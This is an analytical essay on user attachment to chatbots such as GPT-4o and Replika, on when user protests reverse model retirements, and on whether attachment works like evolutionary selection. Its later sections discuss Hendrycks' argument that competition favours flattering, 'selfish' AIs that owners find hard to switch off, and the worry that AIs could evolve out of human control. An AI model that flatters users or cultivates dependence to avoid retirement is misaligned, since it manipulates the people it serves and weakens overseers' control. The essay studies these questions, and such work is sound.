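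Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 after the first week. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month more dependent on it, but they chose how long to spend, so dependence may have caused the extra use. The engaging voice did not make people more dependent. Its users were less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time each day. This comparison slightly favors voice, because people with the engaging voice spent longer with the chatbot, about six minutes a day against four, and holding time constant excludes any effect of those extra minutes.

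A later set of trials varied the model's warmth much more directly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights are public. This let the researchers add a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards a chosen behaviour. The behaviour they chose was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and interest in the user. They could set the vector's strength anywhere from −1, which made the model cold and formal, through 0, which left it unchanged, to +1, which made it extremely friendly.

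Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a model with one of five levels of friendliness for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Each week the participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, the study's main measure of attachment. The friendly models raised this sadness by 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the cold ones. The effect is modest, but because the assignment was random, it is good evidence that a model's manner can cause attachment and not just attract people already inclined to it.

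Attachment peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5, and people found the friendliest model off-putting. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models from 2023 to 2025 on the same behaviour, and the median 2025 model scored about +0.28. Ordinary commercial models were therefore already fairly close to the level that produced the strongest bonds.

Sadness at parting also grew while enjoyment fell. In the first conversation, participants found the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was down to 4. Over the month, 23% of all participants became sadder about the conversations ending while liking the model less. So how strongly users protest may be a poor guide to how much they were still enjoying the model. Sadness at parting rose for every version of the model, even the cold ones, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about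 to lose daily access. An approaching end date may bring out attachment that users had hardly noticed, which could help explain why posts under #keep4o peaked around the February retirement.

Memory made surprisingly little difference to most of the measures, although participants whose model could draw on their earlier chats clearly noticed that it did. People talking to a friendly model without memory even tended to think it was personalised. This is discouraging for Ana. OpenAI carries over her memories when it switches models, but a warm manner seems to do more to create the bond, and the new model may lack it. Participants had only about twenty short conversations, though, and shared history may matter more after a year of evening chats.

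The two research projects don't agree on everything. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who discussed personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations made people rely on the model more than political ones did. The studies used different comparisons and measures, so neither result refutes the other, but together they make it unsafe to assume that intimate subjects always produce attachment.

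None of these trials replaced a participant's chatbot with a different one, so they show how people come to feel sad about losing a model, but not whether a substitute would console them. The friendly models also increased people's wish for AI companionship in general by about 6 points, and another company's model might satisfy that wish. The evidence that some people would accept no substitute comes mainly from what users say about themselves.

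### Why attached users protest instead of leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people unhappy with an organisation have two basic responses. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which they choose. A customer whose bank raises its fees will often just switch, because other banks offer much the same thing.

Users attached to GPT-4o could not easily take the relationship elsewhere, because OpenAI kept the weights private and they had no copy of the model. One user in Lai's sample said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone who thinks of a companion as a set of instructions and memories can try to rebuild it on another platform, as some users of the defunct app Soulmate did, but Rui's user would not have considered the result to be Rui. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship"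 and argues that it left attached users with voice, meaning protest, as their only option.

The posts are consistent with this. Lai found relatively few stories of people moving to other services, and alternatives to GPT-4o were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's data. But people who leave quietly don't keep posting under a campaign's hashtag, so these samples would undercount exit even if it were common. The screenshots of cancelled subscriptions are also inconclusive, because a user who cancels and posts the proof in reply to Altman is both leaving and complaining.

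Attached users also had less reason to keep subscribing once GPT-4o was gone. While paying subscribers could still choose the model, an attached user who cancelled would have lost it immediately. The novelist, by contrast, could take her work to any company whose model wrote good dialogue, and the subscriber who objected on principle could leave without missing anything. Before a retirement, then, the users who complain most may be the least likely to cancel, and a developer that tracks only cancellations will underestimate how attached they are.

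## When user pressure overrides a developer

Users protested loudly over GPT-4o in August 2025 and again in February 2026, but OpenAI gave way only the first time. When a developer does change course after a protest, it may do so for other reasons.

### What counts as an override

An override is a change in a developer's decision that would not have happened without user pressure. To call a change an override, one needs to show that the developer had a settled plan, that users opposed it, that the plan then changed, and that there is good reason to think the pressure caused the change. A plan is settled once the developer has announced it or carried it out.

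Several of OpenAI's reversals fail this test. In February 2026 OpenAI restored GPT-5.2's longer thinking time after finding that it had shortened one setting by accident, so there was no plan to override. In June 2025 it did change its plans when it withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week, but it did so because its own monitoring tools had detected more content flags, not because of user pressure.

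In October 2026, OpenAI cancelled a cut in usage allowances that it had announced to some subscribers by email a month earlier, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Subscribers may well have complained, but OpenAI gave no reason for the reversal, and it raised the allowances on other plans the same day. Without a company statement or other evidence of the cause, this is only a possible case of user pressure overriding a developer.

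Overrides also differ in how much users win:

- Full reversal: the developer undoes its decision and sets no new date for carrying it out.
- Delay: the developer carries out the plan, but later than it intended.
- Partial concession: the developer gives back only part of what it took away, or gives it back only to some users.
- No change: the developer carries out the plan on its original terms.

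The right label can change with time. A reversal turns into a delay if the developer later does what it first planned.

### GPT-4o as a reversal and a delay

The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 meets all four conditions. OpenAI had already removed the model, and Sam Altman offered to restore it a day after the complaints began. OpenAI later wrote that it restored the model "after hearing clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users". Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye* also attributes the decision to the backlash.

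The main rival explanation for GPT-4o's return is the fault in GPT-5's automatic switching, which probably added to the pressure without being the whole reason. The fault made GPT-5 look worse than it was, and OpenAI might have brought GPT-4o back as a stopgap while it repaired the fault. But a stopgap would have been needed for days or weeks, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o for six months.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, and for them the reversal turned out to be a delay of about six months. The company retired the model on 13 February 2026, 190 days after first removing it. Its explanation also fits a delay, since it said that newer models now met the need for which it had brought GPT-4o back.

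The length of the delay doesn't seem to reflect how attached people were. OpenAI had also removed o3, a reasoning model that people valued mostly for difficult work, and restored it to paying users in the same week as GPT-4o. OpenAI then scheduled o3's retirement from ChatGPT for 26 August 2026, more than a year after its first removal. That delay would be about twice as long as GPT-4o's, although o3 had no comparable campaign behind it.

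User pressure can also come from people who aren't attached to a model. OpenAI cited creative work and a preference for the model's style as its reasons for restoring GPT-4o, and a novelist with no bond to the model could have had both reasons. Turley's surprise at the "level of attachment" suggests that users' bonds partly influenced the company's decision, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the complaints about work would have been enough on their own.

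### Was it just good business?

A sceptic could reply that nobody overrode OpenAI, because the company seems to have been pursuing its commercial interest both before and after the protest. On this view, it tried to simplify its menu, found that it had misjudged its customers, and corrected the mistake to protect its income. Users were cancelling subscriptions, and OpenAI restored the model only to people who paid.

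This objection is right about OpenAI's motives, but it equates the company's first plan with its wider goals. The first plan was to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT and move everyone to GPT-5. The wider goals presumably included keeping and attracting subscribers and offering an easy-to-use product. OpenAI could give up the plan because doing so served those goals better.

To say that users overrode OpenAI's plan means only that they changed a decision the company would otherwise have kept, not that they changed its goals. Similarly, a café owner might stop selling a cake, then bring it back when regulars complain because she wants to keep their business. She wanted to make money both times, but she would have stuck to her first decision if nobody had complained.

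Defined this way, an override is narrower than ordinary responsiveness to customers. In May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1, which had been available only through the API, to ChatGPT "by popular demand". OpenAI was doing what customers asked, but there is no sign that it had decided to keep the model out of the app, so customers had no decision to overturn.

The sceptic is right that no one has shown that users forced a developer to act against what it saw as its interests. In August 2025, users seem instead to have changed OpenAI's view of its interests. Their complaints gave the company information it had lacked, as Turley's surprise suggests, and their cancellations threatened its income.

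OpenAI probably learned much more from the first protest than it could from a second, even a larger one. By January 2026 it already knew that some users were attached to GPT-4o, and it had months of data on how many chose it. The company also had new reasons to retire the model. Futurism points out that GPT-4o had become central to several lawsuits, including some that alleged wrongful death. OpenAI did not cite the lawsuits when it announced the retirement, so their influence on the decision is a plausible guess.

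### Companion apps and the rule change in China

Replika is a companion app from the American company Luka. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from the app, which it had sold as part of a paid plan. Around the same time, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children.

Many users felt they had lost more than a feature. According to Lai's summary, *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* (Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues, 2024) describes people who equated the change with their companion's death. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) found that users who felt their companion's identity had not survived the update were more likely to mourn the companion and to value the new version less.

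In March 2023 Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version, but kept the new policy for newer customers. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, explained the decision as a way to give existing users back the partners they had lost, which is good evidence that pressure caused it. Luka limited the concession to the people who already had a bond to lose.

Attachment was a more direct cause here than with GPT-4o. Luka said it was restoring relationships, whereas OpenAI cited users who needed time to move their creative work.

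Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in 2023. Its users' grief did not affect the closure, and a company that is giving up a product has little reason to fear cancellations. *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) examined how people coped. Lai reports that their responses depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Those who considered it portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who considered it inseparable from the app grieved its death as irrevocable.

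Users who recreate a companion elsewhere can keep something of its persona without having to persuade anyone. This isn't an override, because the first developer's decision stands.

In China, the decision came from the state, whose new rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the country's largest technology companies would disable such agents in response. If the rules left them no choice, neither company could have restored the agents to keep its customers. Users would have had to persuade the regulator, which doesn't depend on their subscriptions.

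### Later models and older voices at OpenAI

OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after releasing it. In January it had said GPT-5.1 was one of the models that met users' wish for a warmer successor to GPT-4o. If Ana had moved her companion Wren to GPT-5.1 on the day OpenAI retired GPT-4o, she would have had to move it again 26 days later. OpenAI made no exception for people who had just switched.

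OpenAI then gave 30 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 27 June, though its release notes list the model as gone on the 26th. OpenAI had already shut the model down in the API in July 2025, so this ended ordinary access to it. Older versions of GPT-4o, by contrast, had remained available to programmers. Any mourning for GPT-5.1 or GPT-4.5 did not change OpenAI's timetable.

Users had more success defending ChatGPT's Standard Voice, a 2023 mode that turned speech into text, had a text model answer, and read the answer aloud. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire the mode after 30 days, leaving users with Advanced Voice, which was faster and allowed interruptions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* reported that many people preferred the sound they knew.

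They complained partly out of attachment and partly for other reasons, as users did with GPT-4o. One Reddit user had spoken to a voice called Cove for over a year and described it as one of the most comforting parts of using ChatGPT. Others found Advanced Voice superficial or badly acted. In the forum thread *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users*, subscribers to the most expensive plan objected that the change would disrupt their work.

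OpenAI called off the retirement on 9 September, the day it was due. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* quotes the notice, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the voice was "special to many" and promised to keep it while improving Advanced Voice. The timing and the notice make this as clear an override as the return of GPT-4o. OpenAI also implied that the reprieve was temporary, and users in the thread *Please don't retire standard voice* understood it that way.

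Yet it has lasted longer than GPT-4o's. A user who posted *Standard voice now marked legacy. please keep standard voice!* could still use the mode after OpenAI launched its next generation of voices in July 2026. OpenAI had labelled it "legacy", but the user could find no removal date. The release notes from late June to 30 October 2026 don't include one either.

A separate plea to keep tts-1 and tts-1-hd, two older OpenAI models that read text aloud, has so far failed. Programmers use them to give their products a voice. OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it would shut both down on 6 January 2027, and in November it still listed that date. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum headed "familiar voices matter" had attracted 3 replies and 292 views by mid-November. A thread about why the shutdown email didn't match the official list had nearly four times as many views.

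| Case | The developer's decision | What user pressure achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | End erotic role-play | Partial concession, for existing users only |
| Soulmate, 2023 | Close the app | No change |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Remove it from ChatGPT without notice | Reversal for paying users, later a delay of six months |
| Standard Voice, September 2025 | Retire it after 30 days | Reversal so far, which OpenAI presented as temporary |
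| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Retire it after 15 days | No change |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.5, 2026 | Retire them from ChatGPT | No change |
| Human-like agents in China, July 2026 | Disable them as new rules take effect | No known change |
| tts-1 and tts-1-hd, January 2027 | Shut them down in the API | No change by November 2026 |

### How rare reversals are

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed, which makes overrides look more common than they are. OpenAI's list of API deprecations gives a rough idea of what usually happens. Leaving out repeated entries and features that aren't models, it contains about 75 model names with shutdown dates between March 2023 and 23 July 2026. Some of these are different names for the same model. None of the entries records a cancelled retirement.

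At most three of these retirements seem to have been delayed. In March 2023, OpenAI gave programmers three days' notice that it would end access to code-davinci-002, a model for writing code. Researchers protested that they could no longer repeat published experiments without it, and OpenAI kept it available to them. The model appears again in a group scheduled for shutdown in January 2024. This looks like another case of users overriding the developer, and these users needed the model for their work.

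The other two are less certain. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 appears under shutdown dates in both March and October 2026. OpenAI's summer list also shows a speech model, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, as shut down in July 2026, but the November list shows it as available until January 2027. At least one user had complained that its replacement was a much worse actor. OpenAI didn't explain either change of date, and both could be mistakes in the lists.

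OpenAI has cancelled none of about 75 retirements and delayed at most three (4%). These weren't independent cases, though, because OpenAI usually retires models in batches, and it made only 16 announcements. Even if it had a 17% chance of cancelling each batch, it would cancel none of the 16 about one time in twenty. The record is therefore evidence that cancellations are uncommon, but it can't show that they are as rare as the count of 75 suggests.

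Cancelled retirements could also be missing from a list of deprecations, because OpenAI might delete the entry for a model it decided to keep. Comparing the July and November versions provides a partial check. The July list included 18 models due to shut down between December 2026 and January 2027, and all 18 were still listed in November with the same dates. They included gpt-realtime, a speech model that users in at least two forum threads had asked OpenAI to keep.

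These figures are a better guide to programmers' chances of a reversal than to those of ChatGPT users. Businesses that call a model through the API usually get months of notice and can test a replacement, and they are less likely to grieve the old model. In ChatGPT, OpenAI removed eight models in August 2025 and soon restored several, so reversals there were briefly common. Since February 2026 it has retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.5 from the app, and its release notes record no return for any of them.

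### What the successful protests had in common

Users of consumer apps succeeded most clearly with Replika, GPT-4o in August 2025 and Standard Voice. In each case, some of the people who complained were paying customers. Luka had sold erotic role-play as part of a subscription, OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to subscribers, and some defenders of Standard Voice were on the Pro plan. But people also paid for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1, so having paying customers is not enough to save a model.

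Sudden removal helped users prevail in two of the cases. Luka and OpenAI each took something away without warning, so even people with no attachment to it could object to how it was done. The developers could also concede that they had moved too fast without conceding that their plans were wrong. Standard Voice is an exception, because OpenAI had given 30 days' notice. OpenAI later gave the same notice for GPT-4.5 and went ahead with the removal.

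The difference between those two may be the cost of keeping them. GPT-4.5 took a great deal of computing power to run, according to Altman, while Standard Voice could use the text models that OpenAI was running anyway. Restoring GPT-4o in August was also fairly cheap because OpenAI was still serving it through the API, although TechRepublic reported that Altman warned of limited capacity that week. Luka still had the earlier version of Replika and could let users switch back to it. In each case the developer could also meet users' demands without making a long-term commitment.

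Three successes are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters. The most useful comparison is between OpenAI's two attempts to retire GPT-4o, which involved the same model and many of the same defenders. In February 2026 those defenders were still attached to it, some were still paying, and their protest on X was larger than before. But OpenAI had given notice, few people were choosing the model, and the matching API version was due to shut down four days later, so keeping it in ChatGPT would have meant running it for the app alone. Users were strongly attached both times, so attachment alone can't explain why OpenAI gave way only once.

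## What it would take for attachment to act as selection

In August 2025, users got GPT-4o back, which kept it in service for another six months. Attachment could also shape later models, but only if the models people grow attached to left more successors than other models and those successors resembled them. Biologists call this kind of process selection and have worked out the conditions under which it occurs. Those conditions don't involve genes, so one can ask whether chatbots meet them.

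### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Differences in success: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
- Inheritance: offspring take after their parents.

In 1970 Lewontin required success itself to be inherited. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that this is stricter than necessary. If tall plants leave more offspring in one generation and pass on their height, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to success from then on. Similarly, warm chatbots that did well in 2025 could leave warm successors in a market that no longer rewards warmth.

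The inheritance condition also requires only that offspring be more like their own parents than like a randomly chosen member of the parents' generation, so they don't have to be close copies. Many users found GPT-5 very unlike GPT-4o, but it could still have inherited something from GPT-4o if it resembled that model more than it resembled other companies' chatbots of the same period.

Godfrey-Smith also requires that the trait help cause the success. Otherwise the success may be an accident, or the trait may spread only because it accompanies another one that people want. GPT-4o had an enormous number of users, but it was also the default in the most popular chatbot, and a colder model in the same position would have had an enormous number too. And if people kept a warm model because it wrote good fiction, warmth could spread without attachment playing any part.

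Populations can meet these conditions more or less fully. Godfrey-Smith developed this idea in a 2009 book, and Boudry and Friederich apply it to AI in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). Godfrey-Smith places populations along several scales, such as how faithfully parents pass on their traits and how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. In clear cases of natural selection, there is plenty of variation, copying is faithful, and most changes are small. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at each other's expense without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but never vary.

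AI models are some way from the clear cases of selection. Developers change many things at once when they build a new model, and they borrow ideas from rivals, so a model can resemble several "parents" from different companies. We can therefore show fairly easily that chatbots meet Lewontin's conditions to some degree, but we learn little from this about how much selection explains.

### Keeping a model without copying it

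Godfrey-Smith describes a population with two types of individual, A and B, in which disease kills more Bs than As. The proportion of As rises although nobody has reproduced. He calls this culling and treats it as part of natural selection but not enough on its own. His definition also excludes any change that comes from some individuals living on after they have finished reproducing.

Suppose three chatbots score 2, 5 and 8 for warmth, and their developer retires the least warm. The average warmth of the chatbots on offer rises from 5 to 6.5 without anyone training a new one. If the developer kept the other two because users were attached to them, attachment has changed which chatbots people can use. But once the developer retires those two as well, the change will last only if their successors inherited some of their warmth.

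GPT-4o's return was a change of this temporary kind. It kept a model in service, which is persistence but not, by itself, selection. OpenAI also restored o3 and kept it for longer, so this wasn't a clear case of warm models outlasting cold ones.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) defines success more broadly, to include staying in existence. He compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one that its owners find hard to do without, and expects the second to survive. By this definition, GPT-4o succeeded for six months, but that doesn't settle whether its traits would outlive it.

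Persistence can still lead to reproduction. OpenAI could have used conversations and feedback from GPT-4o's extra six months to train later models. If this training made those models warmer, attachment would have had an effect that outlasted the retirement. GPT-4o's return would then have been one step in a process of selection, and training would have been the step that passed on its warmth.

### Weights, personas and traits

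Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. A replicator is something that gets copied, such as a gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as something that interacts as a whole with its environment, and how it fares determines which replicators get copied. A rabbit is an interactor because foxes chase rabbits, not rabbit genes. When Ana chats with her companion Wren, she interacts with the persona, not the weights or saved text behind it. She may therefore become attached to something other than what gets copied.

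| Candidate | What varies | What people copy | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers in different models and versions | The files, exactly or as a starting point for more training | How many later models start from them |
| Personas | Names, instructions, memories and manner | The saved text | How many people use the persona or a version of it |
| Traits | How warm or flattering different models are | Training data, methods and style, by any route | How common the trait is in later models |

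Weights are the easiest to copy faithfully. OpenAI copies a model's weights each time it loads the model onto another server, and a popular model needs more servers. Attachment could therefore increase the number of copies, but they are all identical, and OpenAI can clear them from its servers when demand falls. A set of weights has descendants that differ from it only when someone trains it further, as OpenAI may have done for some of its updates to GPT-4o. If the weights are private, only the developer can decide to do this.

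The campaigners' demands would therefore have had different effects. If OpenAI only promised not to delete GPT-4o's weights, the model would persist in storage. If it published them, as the petition for open weights asked, anyone with enough hardware could train new versions, and users' attachment could influence which versions people kept and developed. None of the other demands would have allowed new versions that OpenAI had not chosen.

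Personas depend less on the developer. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) argues that for AI devices to reproduce, someone need only transfer the algorithms from a parent's device to one meant for its offspring. He was describing devices that people would pass on to their children, but a persona's text is just as easy to transfer. Suppose Ana posts Wren's instructions on a forum, fifty people try them, and some change a line or two before passing them on. The versions that people grow fond of will spread further. All three of Lewontin's conditions then hold, and attachment directly causes the differences in success.

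However, most companions have one user. When Ana moves Wren to a new model, the persona persists but does not multiply. Copying can also be unfaithful, because strangers who run Wren's instructions on another model may not get the manner that Ana was attached to.

The claim that users keep favoured traits alive is usually about traits such as warmth, whichever model shows them. A trait isn't copied on its own, as a file is, so the population still consists of models, and the trait becomes more or less common or strong among them. Models can inherit traits in many ways. Hendrycks argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits something from its predecessors, because developers reuse successful designs and datasets, and he counts imitation as inheritance too.

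This breadth makes the claim about traits the easiest to satisfy and the easiest to get wrong. A company might make its next model warm because a survey found that customers like warmth. Warm models would then become more common, even if no earlier model had left a successor. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection explains less as innovations pass back and forth between companies, because the lines of descent become tangled. Attributing the change to selection requires showing that later models are warm because particular earlier models were warm and did well.

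### Choosing and breeding

Darwin introduced natural selection by first describing how farmers and pigeon fanciers bred animals. In what he called methodical selection, a breeder has a goal and picks parents to suit it. In unconscious selection, people keep or favour the animals they like best and alter the breed without planning to. In natural selection, nobody chooses, and the animals that cope best with their surroundings leave more young.

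All three meet Lewontin's conditions, so Godfrey-Smith sees no need to separate natural from artificial selection when defining the process. The two kinds of selection can still produce very different animals, which is why Boudry and Friederich insist on the distinction. They classify a species as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Chatbots are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide whether to build a new model and when to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

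Developers practise something like methodical selection when they test several versions of a model and release the one that best fits their plan. Attached users are closer to Darwin's unconscious selectors. Ana wants to talk to Wren tomorrow evening and probably has no opinion on how warm chatbots should be in 2028. If enough people like her keep choosing the warmer of two replies, or paying for the warmer of two products, they could make later models warmer without meaning to.

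But the comparison isn't exact, because a shepherd who keeps his favourite dog's puppies is deciding which dogs breed, while the users who liked GPT-4o didn't decide what OpenAI built next. Attachment could affect later models only through a selection channel, meaning some way for users' feelings to influence which variants leave successors. Two possible channels are subscription income and the ratings used in preference training. A developer can weaken them by ignoring the income or discounting the ratings.

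### Warmth in numbers

A developer might want cooler models at the same time as users favour warmer ones. George Price published an equation in 1970 that shows how two such forces combine. In the form that Godfrey-Smith gives, it reads:

Δ*Z̄* = Cov(*w*, *Z*) + E_w(Δ*Z*)

- *Z* is the trait of each model in the current generation, here its warmth on a scale from 0 to 10.
- *Z̄* is the average of *Z* over all the current models, and Δ*Z̄* is how much that average changes from this generation to the next.
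- *w* is a model's relative success, which is its number of successors divided by the average number. A model with exactly average success has *w* = 1.
- Cov(*w*, *Z*) is the covariance of success and warmth. To find it, multiply each model's success by its warmth, average the results, and subtract average success times average warmth. It is positive when warmer models tend to leave more successors.
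- Δ*Z* is the average warmth of a model's successors minus the model's own warmth.
- E_w(Δ*Z*) is the average of Δ*Z* over the current models, weighted by success, so that models with more successors count for more.

The covariance can be called the selection term and the weighted average the inheritance term.

Suppose the three invented chatbots, with warmth 2, 5 and 8, leave one, two and three successors. The average is two, so their relative success is 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Multiplying each chatbot's relative success by its warmth gives 1, 5 and 12, which average 6. Average relative success times average warmth is 1 × 5 = 5. The selection term is therefore 6 − 5 = 1, so average warmth would rise by one point if every successor were exactly as warm as its parent.

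Now suppose the developers want less warmth and make every successor 1.5 points cooler than its parent. The inheritance term is −1.5, and the average changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Averaging the successors' warmth directly gives the same answer. One has a warmth of 0.5, two have 3.5 and three have 6.5, so the average is 4.5, down from 5.

| What developers do to successors | Selection term | Inheritance term | New average warmth |
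|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the parent's warmth | +1 | 0 | 6 |
| Make each 0.5 points cooler | +1 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Make each 1.5 points cooler | +1 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Give every one a warmth of 4 | +1 | −2 | 4 |

In this example, selection overtakes design in the second row, where average warmth rises even though developers made every successor cooler than its parent. In the third row, the average falls, as developers intended, but selection still has an effect, because the average would have fallen to 3.5 instead of 4.5 if all three chatbots had left the same number of successors. So attachment may have slowed the change even if chatbots become cooler over the years, and if they become warmer, the reason may simply be that developers wanted warmer models.

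In the fourth row, the developers have complete control. They give every successor the same warmth, whatever its parent was like, so the result doesn't depend on which chatbot had the most successors. The selection term is still +1, which may seem odd. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a version of the equation that compares success with the warmth of the successors, which would put selection at 0 and design at −1. The two versions agree on the third row. Godfrey-Smith argues that neither version is better in principle, because each mixes success and inheritance somewhere. The total change is therefore certain, but the amount credited to selection can depend on the version used.

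For selection to overcome 1.5 points of cooling with the same three chatbots, users would have to favour warmth much more strongly. The chatbots' relative success would have to be more unequal than 0.25, 1 and 1.75, so the warmest would need more than seven successors for every one of the coldest, compared with three in the original example. Selection also tends to reduce the variation it depends on. Half of the six successors in the third row already share the highest warmth. If each point of warmth brought the same advantage as before, the selection term in the next generation would be only about 0.83. The developers could cool the models by another 1.5 points, which would outweigh selection by more than before unless new variation appeared.

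Warmth may also help only up to a point, as Kirk and colleagues found for attachment. Suppose the three chatbots had relative success of 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75, with the chatbot with a warmth of 5 doing best. The selection term would be zero, even though attachment had made one chatbot twice as successful as the others. Biologists call this stabilising selection, because it favours the middle of the range. Typical models in 2025 were still below the peak for attachment, so if attachment does bring success, it would probably favour warmer models for a while and then stop.

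The equation applies to any cause of success, so a positive selection term doesn't show that attachment was the cause. The warmest chatbot might have had three successors because it was the cheapest to run. Attributing them to attachment would require separate evidence that the chatbot's warmth made people attached, that their attachment led the developer to build more successors from it, and that it would have had fewer successors if people had been less attached.

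### Competition or domestication

Hendrycks expects selection to give AI systems traits that nobody would want. He argues that competition between companies and between countries will shape AI more than its designers' intentions will, and that selection under these conditions favours selfishness. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Companies copy and improve products that sell well, and a product can sell well by seeming more useful than it is. If people reward the answers they hope to hear, the systems that flatter them will do better.

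He also predicted something very like the fight over GPT-4o. In an appendix published more than a year before OpenAI released the model, he wrote that people would form emotional bonds with AIs that were charming or funny, or that imitated dead relatives, and that plans to destroy such AIs would cause outrage. The plan to retire GPT-4o did cause outrage, but this only delayed the retirement. He also made a larger prediction, that such traits will become common across generations of AI. Supporting it requires evidence about inheritance, which a protest can't provide.

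Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. His conclusion about selfishness requires blind selection, in which nobody picks the winners. They argue that as long as people decide which AIs to build and release, the result depends on what those people want.

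They also doubt that competition makes human control meaningless. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators step in. They think people can steer a model without understanding how it works inside, just as farmers improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because people can use it for so many purposes. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copied themselves without supervision could be very dangerous.

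Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He doesn't find the distinction between natural and artificial selection useful, because people under competitive pressure often can't choose what they would ideally want. A company that removes a profitable but harmful trait may lose customers to one that keeps it. He expects competition to stop developers from making their models much less warm, while Boudry and Friederich expect developers, customers and regulators to keep control of both terms of the Price equation.

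The domestication argument is less reassuring about attachment than about AIs that seize power. Customers generally want safe flights, but many also want a companion that agrees with them. Boudry himself says in a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that companies, regulators and consumers have pushed AI to be obedient and helpful, to the point of being annoyingly "sycophantic". He and Friederich also point out that fighting dogs are domesticated, so domestication doesn't make an animal safe. A chatbot that flatters lonely people could be thoroughly domesticated and have no purpose of its own. Saying that it manipulates its users in order to survive would be like saying that a spaniel's genes grew floppy ears to trick breeders, which Boudry and Friederich consider misleading.

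Boudry's essay answers *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry). They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Even if the company that trains a model selects for docility, platforms that build on the model may select for engagement, meaning whatever keeps people using it.

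Boudry answers that this is still breeding, only with many breeders. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties through countless separate and often unconscious decisions, and tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes for their own profit. He adds that people with different tastes are likely to pull AI in different directions. That argument holds for dogs, but it may be weaker for chatbots, since friendlier models increased attachment on average in trials by Kirk and colleagues. If most people respond similarly to warmth, many people choosing independently could still push AI in the same direction.

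The exchange continued in July 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defended their warning about AIs that evolve out of human control. They appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious harm. Their warning has little to do with users who want an old chatbot back. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* is more relevant to attachment. In it, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the line between breeder and ecosystem settings is of little use to regulators until someone can measure when a system has crossed it. The claim that attachment overtakes design has the same problem, because nobody can test it without figures for both success and inheritance.

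### A very small population

Selection is most useful as an explanation when many individuals reproduce many times, because luck then tends to average out. A handful of companies decide which leading chatbots to build, and each offers only a few at a time. Hendrycks acknowledges that selection would be weak if there were few different AIs, or if they changed slowly or faced little competition. He expects none of these conditions to hold for future AI agents, but the first fairly describes the menu of models in ChatGPT.

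With only three invented chatbots, luck could easily look like selection. Suppose chance alone determined which chatbot left one successor, which left two and which left three. Of the six equally likely ways to assign these numbers, one produces the original example, with a selection term of +1, and two others produce a term of +0.5. So warmth would seem to have an advantage half the time. With ten chatbots, each leaving a different number of successors, those numbers would match the exact order of warmth by chance only about once in 3.6 million tries.

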